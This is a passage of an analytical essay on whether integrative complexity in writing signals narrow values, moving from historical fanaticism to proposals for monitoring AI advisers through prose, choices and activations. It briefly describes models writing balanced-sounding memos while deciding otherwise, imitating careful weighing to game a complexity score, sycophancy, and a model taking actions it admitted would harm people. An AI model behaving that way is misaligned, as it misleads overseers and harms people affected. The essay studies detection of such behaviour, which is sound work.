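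How much people wrote explains some of this. In the 2019 data, people who wrote more were slightly more accurate (.12), and both kinds of complexity correlated with length at over .70. Holding length constant, and assuming a correlation of .75 for each, dialectical complexity's correlation with accuracy falls only to about .17, while that of elaborative complexity nearly vanishes, at .03. Karvetski and colleagues expected this difference, because people who give many arguments for one side tend to be more confident, and geopolitical forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident.

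In the earlier tournaments, the organisers randomly assigned some people to receive training in probability or to work in teams. Both groups became more accurate. They also wrote with more dialectical complexity, but only by 0.04 points for training and 0.08 for teams on the seven-point scale, with length held constant. Such small increases are unlikely to explain much of the improvement in accuracy.

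A good reason for a forecast can also be very simple. When forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer, one noted that the last known launch had been in 2017. That sentence would score 1 for complexity, if it could be scored at all, but it starts from how often the event happens, and forecasters who regularly did this were more accurate. In the earlier tournaments, the correlation between this habit and accuracy was .32, slightly higher than the correlation between complexity and accuracy.

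*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* used the language model GPT-4o to rate 55,463 explanations from the same earlier tournaments on sixty patterns of reasoning, each scored from 0 to 2. It combined the ratings into one score, giving more weight to patterns that helped predict accuracy. This score had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. For a similar combination of older measures, including AutoIC's, the correlations were .06 and .39.

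In the seasonal score, oversimplifying a complicated situation counted against forecasters more than any other pattern, while acknowledging considerations that point in different directions had no weight. That acknowledgment could still have been related to accuracy, because the method drops a pattern if the others already supply the same information. It was also measured with a rough three-point rating, not a full complexity score. Still, the result suggests that considering both sides may help mainly through the habits that tend to accompany it, such as checking past cases and avoiding excessive confidence. The researchers measured only correlations, so they can't say whether any of these habits improves accuracy.

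In one part of the study, human readers tended to rate longer explanations as more useful (usefulness ratings correlated at .62 with a measure of length), even though length was almost unrelated to the forecast's accuracy. People who admire complex prose may be making the same mistake.

Forecasters also have to predict only what will happen, not judge whether it should. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, the moderates in the slavery debate correctly predicted that the abolitionists' demands could lead to a terrible war or break up the Union, but most people now think they were wrong about whether abolition was worth that risk.

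### Berlin's argument

Even if weighing several values doesn't make people right, it might make them less dangerous when they are wrong. Isaiah Berlin thought so. In his 1988 address, he imagined someone who believes he can make humanity just, happy and creative for ever. For such an omelette there is "surely no limit to the number of eggs that ...", and Berlin attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao. We can set out the argument as follows:

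1. One value settles every choice.
2. Some people know what that value requires of everyone.
3. A society could realise it completely and permanently.
4. A complete and permanent good is worth any sacrifice.
5. So the people who know may sacrifice anyone to achieve it.

What Berlin called monism included certainty and harmony as well as value monism. A hedonist can be sure that only pleasure matters in itself without knowing whether a revolution would produce more of it. She can also doubt that a perfect society is possible, and think that people can only make life somewhat better or worse. Including certainty and harmony makes Berlin's argument stronger, but it then applies to fewer monists.

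Whether someone with a single value will accept any sacrifice depends on how much good the sacrifice is supposed to do. Suppose a revolution would certainly kill a million people and might save 50 million later. A monist who counts only lives should support it if the chance of success is above 2%. A pluralist who also thinks that killing is wrong in itself, and who treats each person killed as equivalent to ten deaths, should be much more cautious and require a chance above 20%. But the size of the promise matters more here than the number of values. If the revolutionaries promise to save 5 billion people over the centuries, the monist needs a chance above only 0.02% and the pluralist above 0.2%, and an enthusiast will easily believe that the chance is higher than either.

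A cautious monist has good reason to doubt such promises. Following the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, Berlin observed that the eggs are broken but the omelette never appears. If only one in a hundred leaders who felt sure of saving 50 million people was right, the true chance of success is 1%, and even a monist who counts only lives should refuse. She might also adopt a rule against killing for distant benefits, because she knows that people in her position overestimate their chances. Critics reply that she could drop the rule whenever an exception seemed worthwhile. That is a weakness, but a pluralist willing to weigh killing against other things can also talk herself into an exception.

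The content of the value matters too. Someone whose only value is that nobody should use force would be unlikely to kill for it. Jeremy Bentham held that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and he used that belief to argue against cruelty to animals and the punishment of homosexuality. Berlin's examples are people who killed in the name of an ideal, so we can't use them to estimate how many monists did not.

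Pluralists can hold several terrible values. In occupied Poland, German officials disagreed about whether to kill Jewish prisoners at once or keep some alive to work for the war industry. An official who weighed racial ideology against arms production was making a trade-off, and a memo explaining it clearly could have scored 5 for integrative complexity. A pluralist can also refuse, sometimes rightly, to make any compromise on one of her values, as Berlin did over slavery.

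It is still true, more narrowly, that someone who recognises only one value, feels certain what it demands and expects a limitless reward has no reason within his own outlook to spare anyone who stands in the way. A second value might give him a reason if he cares about it enough, and so might doubt or a rule he refuses to break.

### What makes a fanatic

The philosopher Quassim Cassam, in *Extremism* (2021), distinguishes an extremist mindset from extreme positions and extreme methods. The mindset includes a preoccupation with purity and hostility to compromise. Someone with a very unusual political programme may still be willing to compromise.

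In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019), Paul Katsafanas starts from an account he finds in Locke, Hume and Kant, among others, in which a fanatic is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, won't subject it to rational criticism, and claims some authority for it beyond reason. Katsafanas objects that a peaceful and tolerant person could fit this description. A hermit who never questions her vow of silence and leaves others alone would seem to be such a person.

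He proposes instead that fanatics have four features. They hold one or more sacred values, they need to treat these as unconditional in order to hold themselves together, they feel threatened when other people don't share them, and they identify with a group that does. A fanatic need not be a monist, since he or she can hold several sacred values. The hermit may well need her vow, but she doesn't mind that her neighbours talk. On this view, fanaticism depends on how people hold their values, especially on how they react to disagreement.

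Neither philosopher's account makes violence inevitable, and a comparison of two abolitionists shows that devotion, certainty and intolerance need not lead to it. William Lloyd Garrison wanted slavery to end at once, refused to compromise with slaveholders, and publicly burned a copy of the US Constitution in 1854 because it protected them. Yet for most of his career he rejected violence, even in self-defence. John Brown was just as sure that slavery was evil, but he differed from Garrison in believing that he was allowed to use violence against other people to end it. In 1856 he led a party that killed five pro-slavery settlers in Kansas, and three years later he raided a federal arsenal to start an uprising.

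## Whether an AI's prose reveals how narrow its values are

An integrative complexity score doesn't show whether someone's values are good, but it might help show whether an AI system's values are narrowing towards a single one. Developers would have reason to worry about this, because a system that acts on only one value has no reason of its own to protect anything else. They also have plenty of text to score, since a language model can write a thousand memos on the same dispute in an afternoon.

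No published study seems to have scored AI-written text for integrative complexity. The nearest may be *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests models' reasoning about moral questions, including how pluralistic it is, as well as their verdicts. The case for the proposal therefore has to rest on studies of other things, such as which values a model mentions, what it recommends, and how its style changes with its instructions.

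### How a model learns to write and to act

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of mostly human text. At that stage it has no settled style and can continue a fanatic's pamphlet as readily as a judge's opinion. Developers then train it to behave like an assistant. The model produces several responses to a request, people or other models grade them, and training makes responses like the higher-graded ones more likely. Graders can reward style as well as accuracy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewards responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits, and wants the models to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth.

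Developers also train many models to act, for example by running programs or sending messages, and reward them mainly for completing the task. The same network produces the prose and the actions, but the rewards can differ. A grader might reward a memo for sounding fair, while an automatic check rewards an action for its result. This training doesn't ensure that the model acts on the considerations it writes about in the memo.

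There is still some reason to expect an AI's prose to reflect how narrow its values are. People with one dominant value may write more simply than people torn between two, and models learn from the writing of both. If further training pushed a model towards the aims of single-minded writers, the model might pick up their style too.

### The proposal

Suppose that the council responsible for Mill Street consults an AI adviser, which its developer updates every month. Before each release, the new version writes memos on a hundred local disputes. The developer scores them for integrative complexity and investigates if the average has fallen. This would work as an alarm only if five premises are true:

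1. The developer can score the memos reliably.
2. The score reflects considerations that affect what the adviser recommends and does.
3. The score falls when the adviser's values narrow.
4. It falls early enough for somebody to do something about it.
5. It stays informative once developers train models on it.

Even if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%.

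### Scoring AI prose

Certified coders could score the memos as they do people's letters, but a monthly test would need a computer program to do the scoring, and existing programs agree with coders only moderately. AI prose may also cause new scoring errors. The texts that Robertson and colleagues list as having been scored by psychologists include diplomatic messages, political speeches, personal letters and legal judgments, all written by people. If training has given an AI the habit of writing "on the other hand", the scoring program AutoIC will add two points to nearly every memo, even when no second consideration follows.

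Difficult language could also mislead a scorer. *About the cognitive effort and moral-emotional language of LLM arguments* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) used data from an experiment with 1,251 participants to compare arguments by language models and by people, and found that the models' arguments had more complex grammar and vocabulary. But the Mill Street resident who wrote about ox-carts and turnpikes also used difficult language, and he scored 1 for integrative complexity.

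Another language model might avoid these mistakes, but two models can apply the same instructions differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 graded pairs of political answers for even-handedness. Claude seems to have given more weight than GPT-5 did to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation. If a developer switched scorers between releases, the average score could fall even if the memos stayed the same.

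In other ways, models are easier to study than people. A developer can put the same questions to every version of a model under the same conditions, which a historian can't do with prime ministers. The developer can also collect enough memos to make chance errors very small.

More memos on the same question don't help, though, if the result depends on how the developer worded the question. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in May 2022 Google's LaMDA model gave divergent answers to questions about family that differed only in small ways, such as "not important" instead of "unimportant". Models have improved a great deal since then, but a developer should still use many questions. If the change in score varies between questions by about half a point, a test with 20 questions has a standard error of at least 0.11, however many memos the model writes on each.

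A developer could solve most of these practical problems by having coders score a few hundred AI memos and checking a program's scores against theirs. Reliable scoring is probably the easiest of the five premises to make true.

### Both sides in the explanation, the same decision every time

It is harder to show that the considerations in a model's text affect its choices. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares what models write about hard medical decisions with what they decide. Its 50 dilemmas involve four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (letting patients decide for themselves), beneficence (doing what is best for them), nonmaleficence (not causing foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing one person's good fairly against the public's). A language model drafted the cases, and physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60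 and edited about half of the rest.

In one case, a doctor has to decide whether to hold someone against their will in a psychiatric emergency. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. The researchers designed every case so that neither option was better on all the principles involved.

Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, played the role of an experienced physician and answered each case ten times in their own words. For comparison, 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once. Another model labeled each sentence of the models' explanations with the principles it discussed. Two human reviewers checked 1,119 sentences and found the labels justified about 86% of the time.

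Chandak and colleagues measured how well an explanation covered both sides. For each option, they calculated the share of the principles favouring it that the explanation mentioned, then averaged the two shares. For example, an explanation of the psychiatric case that discussed beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy but left out justice would score 1 for the first side and 0.5 for the second, averaging 0.75. The models' average was 0.86.

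| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average coverage of the values on both sides | 0.86 out of 1 |
| Cases in which the median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten | 82% |
| Physicians' split on a typical case | 18 to 7 |
| Decisions that changed when three models saw the same case again | 3% |
| Decisions that changed when the researchers reworded the case | Under 9% |
| Decisions that changed when they reversed the values in it | 23% |

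The models usually mentioned values on both sides and then made the same decision again and again. They were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. When the researchers stopped requiring a choice, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

The comparison with physicians may make the models look more rigid than they are, because it compares one model answering ten times with 25 people each answering once. A single physician might also give the same answer ten times. Coverage also doesn't measure integrative complexity, because an explanation can mention all four principles without saying how they relate, and would then score no higher than 3. A second measure, based on how much of the explanation discussed each value, averaged only 0.61, which suggests that models may write more about the values that favour their choice.

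### Why a repeated answer doesn't prove monism

These results show that a model that explains both sides may still choose the same one every time. But they don't show that the models have only one value. Suppose an agent gives nonmaleficence a weight of 4, autonomy 3, beneficence 2 and justice 2. In the psychiatric case, holding the patient gets 4 + 2 = 6 and letting the patient go gets 3 + 2 = 5. The agent will recommend holding the patient every time, although it counts all four values. An agent that cares only about nonmaleficence will do the same.

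We have to change the case to tell the two agents apart. If the patient no longer benefited from being held, the first agent would compare 4 with 5 and switch, while the second would not. Repeating the original question would not reveal this difference, however many times we asked. Ten identical answers don't even show that a model is certain, since a model with a 95% chance of choosing an option each time would choose it ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

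Models changed their decisions much more often when Chandak and colleagues reversed the values in a case than when they reworded it, so the models were responding to more than the wording. This doesn't prove pluralism, because an agent with one value would also change its decision if the reversal affected that value. Most decisions stayed the same, but the unchanged parts of the case may have been enough to settle it, so this doesn't prove monism either.

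The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gave the four values by finding the weights that best predicted its decisions across all 50 cases. Equal weights fit the decisions significantly worse for ten of the twelve models. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

The formula gives every value a positive share, even one with no influence, so those shares don't show that these four models gave autonomy any weight. If a model's fitted weights were 0.5 for one value and zero for the other three, the formula would report shares of about 69%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The results also depend on how doctors classify the options. When other physicians reclassified them, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value. The study is therefore weak evidence about how many values any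 one model has, though it is good evidence that models differ in their priorities.

### Recognising a view and leaving it alone

Nurit Novis-Deutsch, Zohar Elyoseph and Tal Elyoseph of the University of Haifa found a different gap in *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026). Their questionnaire, *The magic wand survey*, describes 12 pairs of people who disagree. For example, Anne thinks murderers deserve the death penalty, and Bethany thinks nobody should ever execute them. Respondents choose the person they identify with more and rate how important the issue is. They then rate from 1 to 5 whether both views could be legitimate and how likely they would be to use a magic wand that painlessly makes everyone agree with the person they chose.

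Novis-Deutsch and colleagues measured cognitive pluralism by the rating of legitimacy and behavioural pluralism by reluctance to use the wand. According to Israel National News, they tested ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30 times each and compared them with 335 people. The chatbots were more likely than people to accept that both views could be legitimate, but only about as willing to leave the disagreement alone, and less willing on some moral issues. Most of them chose to convert supporters of the death penalty. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralistic chatbot and ChatGPT 4o the least.

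The ranking is out of date, since newer models have replaced all four chatbots. The study also doesn't show whether complex prose predicts conduct, because the chatbots were told not to explain their answers. It compared one set of ratings with another, and its measure of behaviour was a prediction about an imaginary wand.

Using the wand isn't a sign of monism either. One of the pairs is a professional thief and a man who works for his living, and someone with many values might also want to convert the thief. But the study does give a reason not to assume that a model would leave people free to hold an opposing view just because it describes that view respectfully.

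Other research finds similar gaps between stated values and choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), both people's and models' answers to a standard values questionnaire corresponded only modestly to their choices in realistic scenarios. Asking a model to reason first may not close the gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue they then wrote in 4,941 scenarios, and found consistent mismatches even when the models reasoned explicitly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model tested by the UK AI Security Institute often took an action even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that the action would harm real people.

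The reasons a model gives may still affect its choices. A developer could test one adviser by changing a consideration and seeing whether the recommendation changes too. If the adviser's memos always discuss trade at the shops, but it recommends closing Mill Street whether the shops would lose 1% of their trade or 60%, the discussion probably isn't affecting its recommendation.

### Style without values, and values without style

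Even if a language model's reasons affect its choices, its complexity score might not fall when its values narrow. In the value pluralism model, people with one dominant value write in simple terms because they face no painful conflict between values. This explanation may not apply to a language model, because training may have taught it to set out both sides of every dispute, even when one side has no effect on its decision.

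The adviser's score could therefore depend mostly on its style:

| | Balanced style | Terse style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Several values affect its choices** | High score | Low score: a false alarm |
| **One value affects its choices** | High score: no alarm | Low score: a correct alarm, by luck |

Instructions alone can change a model's style a lot. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) had models describe birds and cars in the voices of people of different ages. As the personas got older, the school grade needed to read the descriptions rose from about the 4th to the 9th for birds, and from the 3rd to about the 10th for cars. Reading level isn't integrative complexity, but a user could just as easily tell the adviser to write like a judge or a campaigner. Its memos would probably become more or less complex without any retraining.

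Asking for complexity doesn't reliably produce it, either. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), models rewrote answers at several levels of complexity. The versions meant to be more complex were generally longer, but they sometimes contained less jargon and information. A developer who judged the adviser's memos by length could easily mistake wordiness for more complex reasoning.

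A terse style causes the opposite mistake. Suppose that users complain about long memos and the developer trains the adviser to be brief. Last month it explained how closing Mill Street only in school hours would protect most children at little cost to the shops. This month it writes:

> Close Mill Street in school hours. It's the safest affordable option.

The score might drop from 5 to 2 even though the adviser weighs safety against trade as before. Changes in style could be much more common than changes in values. If 10 of a developer's 50 updates made the style terser and one narrowed the model's values, an alarm triggered by all 11 would be false 10 times. Keeping the instructions and the length of the memos the same would prevent some of these false alarms, but not those caused by training for a new style.

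An experiment could show whether narrower values affect prose on their own. Researchers could take copies of one model and reward some for decisions that serve only safety and others for decisions that balance safety against trade, without rewarding any particular style. They could train a third group only to be brief. Coders would then score every memo without knowing which copy wrote it. The proposal would look promising if the safety-only copies wrote more simply than the balanced ones, especially if their dialectical complexity fell by more than their elaborative complexity.

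An easier test would use the models' answers to the medical cases, which Chandak and colleagues have published. There should be about 6,000 explanations (12 models and 50 cases, with ten answers per case from each model). Coders could score a sample to see whether a model's explanations are more complex when a case sets two values of nearly equal weight against each other. The value pluralism model predicts this for people. If it isn't true of language models, there is little reason to expect their complexity scores to fall as one value comes to dominate.

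### Whether the warning would come in time

A score could fall when values narrow and still fall too late. Suppose that closing Mill Street all day, instead of only in school hours, would prevent two more injuries a year and cost the shops ten more units of trade. The adviser counts each injury as 1 and each unit of trade as 0.5. The extra trade is worth 5 and the injuries 2, so it recommends school hours. Then an update lowers the weight of trade to 0.1. Now the extra trade is worth only 1, so the adviser recommends closing the street all day:

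> An all-day closure would prevent two more injuries a year than a school-hours closure, but the shops would lose more trade. I think preventing those injuries is worth the extra loss.

This memo states a trade-off and uses it to choose a policy, so it would probably score about the same as the memo it replaced. The adviser has changed its exchange rate fivefold, and its recommendation has changed as a result, but it still gives trade some weight and so can discuss it honestly. If the score falls only when trade disappears from the memos, the warning comes after the adviser's conduct has already changed. Measures based on choices could detect the new exchange rate sooner.

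How much a delay matters depends on when the model's values change. If they narrow during training, the developer can score the model's writing before release, and even a late fall in the score might come early enough. But a model might write balanced memos in a test and pursue a single aim only during long tasks with little supervision. Scoring the test memos would then give no warning.

Research on people doesn't show how much warning a model's prose would give before its conduct changes. Attackers' statements became simpler before surprise attacks, but this may have been because their leaders were exhausted. A model doesn't get exhausted in the same way, and nobody has measured whether its prose becomes simpler beforehand.

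### Once developers train on the score

Developers already train models to do something close to what earns a high dialectical complexity score. According to Fortune, Anthropic has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of even-handedness, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) explains that the test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

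Developers also have commercial reasons to make their models sound balanced. Fortune reports that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". There are good reasons to train a model to describe both sides of a political dispute fairly, but a balanced answer from such a model is weak evidence that it would weigh both sides in a decision. A politician's balanced speech is likewise weaker evidence if her speechwriter always includes a paragraph for the other side.

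Training directly on integrative complexity could make this worse. If a grader rewarded the adviser more for a score of 5 than for a score of 1, the adviser could earn the higher reward by weighing more considerations or by writing as if it had. The second may be easier to learn. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) describes interviews in which chatbots sometimes avoided hard trade-offs or fell back on generic "fairness talk". A good grader would give little credit to a memo that only promised to "balance the needs of all stakeholders", but training would then favour more convincing imitations of careful weighing.

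A developer could also improve the text without changing the model that made the decision. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, checking and rewriting the finished dialogue brought it into line with the stated values more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. This is useful if the aim is better dialogue, but if a program edits the adviser's memos before anyone scores them, the score will partly measure the program's edits.

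Developers could keep the score out of training and use it only to decide which models to release. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models have narrow values, and the test catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging 9 of the other 90. Discarding every flagged model leaves 83, of which 2 have narrow values, so the share with narrow values falls from 10% to about 2.4%. But the test missed those two because they write in a complex way, so repeating it is unlikely to find them. If the developer builds later models from the remaining ones, narrow values are most likely to persist in models that write balanced prose.

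## Measuring an AI's value trade-offs from its choices and internal activity

A developer can test whether a consideration affects a model's recommendation by changing what is at stake in the decision. By doing this across many cases, the developer can also infer from the model's choices how much weight it gives each value, and compare those weights between versions, regardless of what is written in the memos.

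### Fitting weights to choices

Suppose the council's AI adviser has to decide which of several hundred streets to close. Each closure would prevent some number of injuries a year and cost the shops some number of units of trade, and the two numbers vary independently. The developer assumes that the adviser scores each closure like this:

score = (weight of safety × injuries prevented) − (weight of trade × trade lost)

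At a score of zero, the adviser is equally likely to recommend either option. The higher the score, the more likely it is to recommend closing the street. Logistic regression, a standard method for analysing choices between two options, finds the weights that make the adviser's actual choices most probable.

Say the weights are 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for trade. The exchange rate is then 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so the adviser would accept one more injury in return for 1.25 units of trade. After an update, the weights are 1.0 and 0.05, and the exchange rate is 20. Both versions may still mention trade in their memos, but their choices differ a lot:

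| Trade lost to prevent one injury | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | Close (score 0.2) | Close (0.95) |
| 2 units | Keep open (−0.6) | Close (0.9) |
| 10 units | Keep open (−7) | Close (0.5) |
| 30 units | Keep open (−23) | Keep open (−0.5) |

A test that used only the first and last rows would miss the change, so the test needs many cases that cover a wide range of stakes. If the options differ by one injury and five units of trade, and closing sometimes helps trade, 100 cases give the new trade weight a standard error of about 0.045, which is too large to distinguish a weight of 0.05 from zero. With 1,600 cases, the standard error is about 0.011.

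The developer should compare exchange rates rather than weights. If both weights doubled, to 2.0 and 1.6, the adviser would choose more consistently, but its exchange rate between safety and shop takings would still be 1.25.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether choices can reveal weights that researchers already know. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five features of the options, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. The models then made new choices for the characters, and the weights fitted to those choices correlated with the assigned ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for the smaller model. When the researchers asked the models to state the weights they were using, the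 stated weights matched the fitted ones less well (.54 and .50).

The gap between choices and words can be much wider partway through training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters in the same way and saved copies during training. In an early copy, the fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the stated weights correlated with the fitted ones at only 0.25. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Relying on the early copy's description of itself would have meant missing most of what it had learned. These weights are for characters the model was playing, and it stated them as a list of numbers rather than in a memo, but the result is a good reason to look at choices as well as words.

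### What would count as monism

A trade weight of 0.05 is very low, but it doesn't make the adviser a monist. If safety alone decided every choice, no amount of trade would change the recommendation. The developer can test this by raising the trade loss to 300 units, then 3,000. If the adviser never switches, the developer should also try cases in which both options are equally safe, because trade might still break ties. For the adviser to count as a monist, safety must also outweigh every other value in every other area. Even then, choices can't show which of an agent's values are basic.

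Most narrowing will fall well short of monism, so a measure of breadth is useful. Ecologists calculate the effective number of species in a wood, which is low if nearly all the trees are oaks. A developer can use the same formula for values by dividing each weight by the total, squaring the resulting shares, adding them up and dividing 1 by the sum. Ten equal weights give 10. Weights of 1.0 and 0.8 give 1.98, and weights of 1.0 and 0.05 give 1.10. The result depends on the units used for each value, so the developer must first put the values on comparable scales, for example by measuring each one against its typical range in the test cases.

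A model that gives one value strict priority in one area need not have narrow values overall. It may refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent, however useful the help would be to that person, yet weigh usefulness against risk when someone wants to remove a wasp nest. Many people with a sacred value likewise make ordinary trade-offs about everything else. The developer should therefore fit the weights on a model's values separately for each area. Otherwise, an update that only added refusals about weapons could look like a general drop in the weight given to helpfulness.

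### Preferences over hundreds of outcomes

Many things a model might value are harder to count than injuries or trade. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent.

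They then gave each outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average, to allow for inconsistent answers. If outcome x has average μx and spread σx, and outcome y has average μy and spread σy, then:

probability of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If two averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 0.5, the model should prefer the outcome with the higher average about 92% of the time. The researchers chose the averages and spreads that best fit each model's answers, and the fit was better for larger models.

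In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), whereas coin tosses would produce cycles 25% of the time. The low rate is strong evidence of coherent preferences, which are compatible with one value or many. It may also overstate how much a model can compare. Someone who thinks two outcomes are incomparable still has to answer "A" or "B", and if her answers vary, the method will record her as indifferent.

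Mazeika and colleagues also estimated exchange rates to measure how models prioritise different goods. For each good, they fitted a curve with diminishing returns, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity. They then calculated how much of one good a model valued as much as a given amount of another. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. However, forced choices are an imperfect guide to models' other behaviour. When the largest models answered open questions in their own words, they picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

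The study didn't measure the breadth of the models' values, but it suggests a way to do so. The researchers scored each outcome for how much power it would give an AI and correlated those scores with the models' utilities. One could also score the outcomes for safety, fairness, knowledge and so on, and see how many of the scores help predict a model's utilities. If only one did, the model's values would look very narrow.

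### Following the weights through training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tracked three weights during training. They used short stories in which someone asks for an opinion of something, such as a cake. The story gives the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight replies (four descriptions and their negations). In an earlier study with the same stories, people who wanted to be both honest and kind tended to describe a bad cake indirectly, for example as "not amazing".

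The researchers assumed that a speaker has three aims: to be informative, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as having a certain mix of honesty and kindness. They scored each reply on each aim. A reply is informative if a listener could work out the star rating from it, and kind if it leads the listener to expect a high one. The researchers then found the three weights that best explained a model's replies. The weights add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls.

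Instructions had a large effect. When Murthy and colleagues told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make the listener feel good, the models put less weight on being informative. The main increase was in the weight on how the speaker comes across, rather than on the listener's feelings, which the researchers see as a sign of sycophancy. The models also reacted more sharply to such instructions than people did, so a developer has to keep the instructions identical when comparing versions of a model.

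The training experiments covered every combination of two open models, two sets of feedback and two training methods, for a total of eight runs. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training on preferences, so a developer who wants to catch narrowing as it happens should test often near the beginning.

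This method measures priority only among three values that the researchers chose in advance. If a model started to favour a fourth value, such as ending the conversation quickly, the method would miss it because the three shares would still add up to one. The fit was also only moderately good. On held-out data from the commercial models, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights picked at random.

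Opinions can change even faster. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on contested topics at many points in their training. As one small model trained on a large collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of that training stage. Later training on people's preferences usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. But neutral answers aren't evidence that the model holds many values. The researchers think it probably learned them from the chatbot, which tended to avoid taking sides.

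### Whether training narrows the values a model expresses

Developers often train a model to score well on a single measure of what people like. Suppose that 60% of graders prefer an answer that stresses liberty and 40% prefer one that stresses equality. If the first answer gets a higher score, the model may learn to give it every time, even though many people wanted the second. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that such training makes models' outputs more uniform and less representative of the range of people's views.

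VALUEFLOW is a set of tools for measuring and adjusting how strongly a text expresses a value. To measure this, it ranks the text against reference texts of known strength and converts the ranking to a score from −10 to 10. Ranking gives more consistent results than asking a model for a score directly. Several models judging the same texts disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value 29% of the time when they ranked the texts and 48% of the time when they scored them directly.

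Kim and colleagues found that one value can crowd out others, though they didn't test whether training narrows values. They told models to express five values at once, one strongly, two weakly, and two negatively. The strong one dominated the answers and sometimes weakened the expression of a value that the models were supposed to support. Since VALUEFLOW covers 32 values, a developer could use it to see how many still appear in a model's answers after each update. This would measure only the breadth of values in what the model writes.

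Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, directly measured how answers narrowed after post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. They collected 16 answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. On a set of questions about contested values, answers from the version trained to reason step by step had 78% less variety than those from the original model. Across their tasks in general, wording stayed as varied as before or became more varied, so a measure based on vocabulary would have missed the narrowing.

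The amount of narrowing depended on the training data. When Olmo's developers retrained the step-by-step version on material from a wider range of sources, it typically regained about 40% of the variety it had lost. But variety isn't the same as having several values. It would be very low in a model that explained the same careful compromise 16 times and high in one that imitated a randomly chosen fanatic each time.

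### Reading priorities from inside the network

A language model processes a request as lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer of its network. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) tried to tell from these activations which of two values a model would put first. They wrote requests that set two values against each other without naming them. For example, asking how to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. They instructed the model to prioritize one value, then repeated the request with the priority reversed. Another model judged how far each answer preserved each value.

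For each pair of values, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations that predicted the judge's verdict. They combined these directions into one axis and gave each of ten values a position on it. The difference between two values' positions shows how to use the axis to predict the verdict when those values conflict, even if the researchers left that pair out when building the axis.

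They compared how well the activations and a text classifier that counts words and pairs of words could predict whether an answer would break the stated priority. The scores below give the chance that a method assigns a higher violation score to a randomly chosen answer that broke the priority than to a randomly chosen answer that followed it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| When the prediction is made | Activations | Text classifier |
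| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model writes anything | 0.79–0.88 | 0.68–0.70 |
| After the full answer | 0.87–0.92 | 0.83–0.86 |

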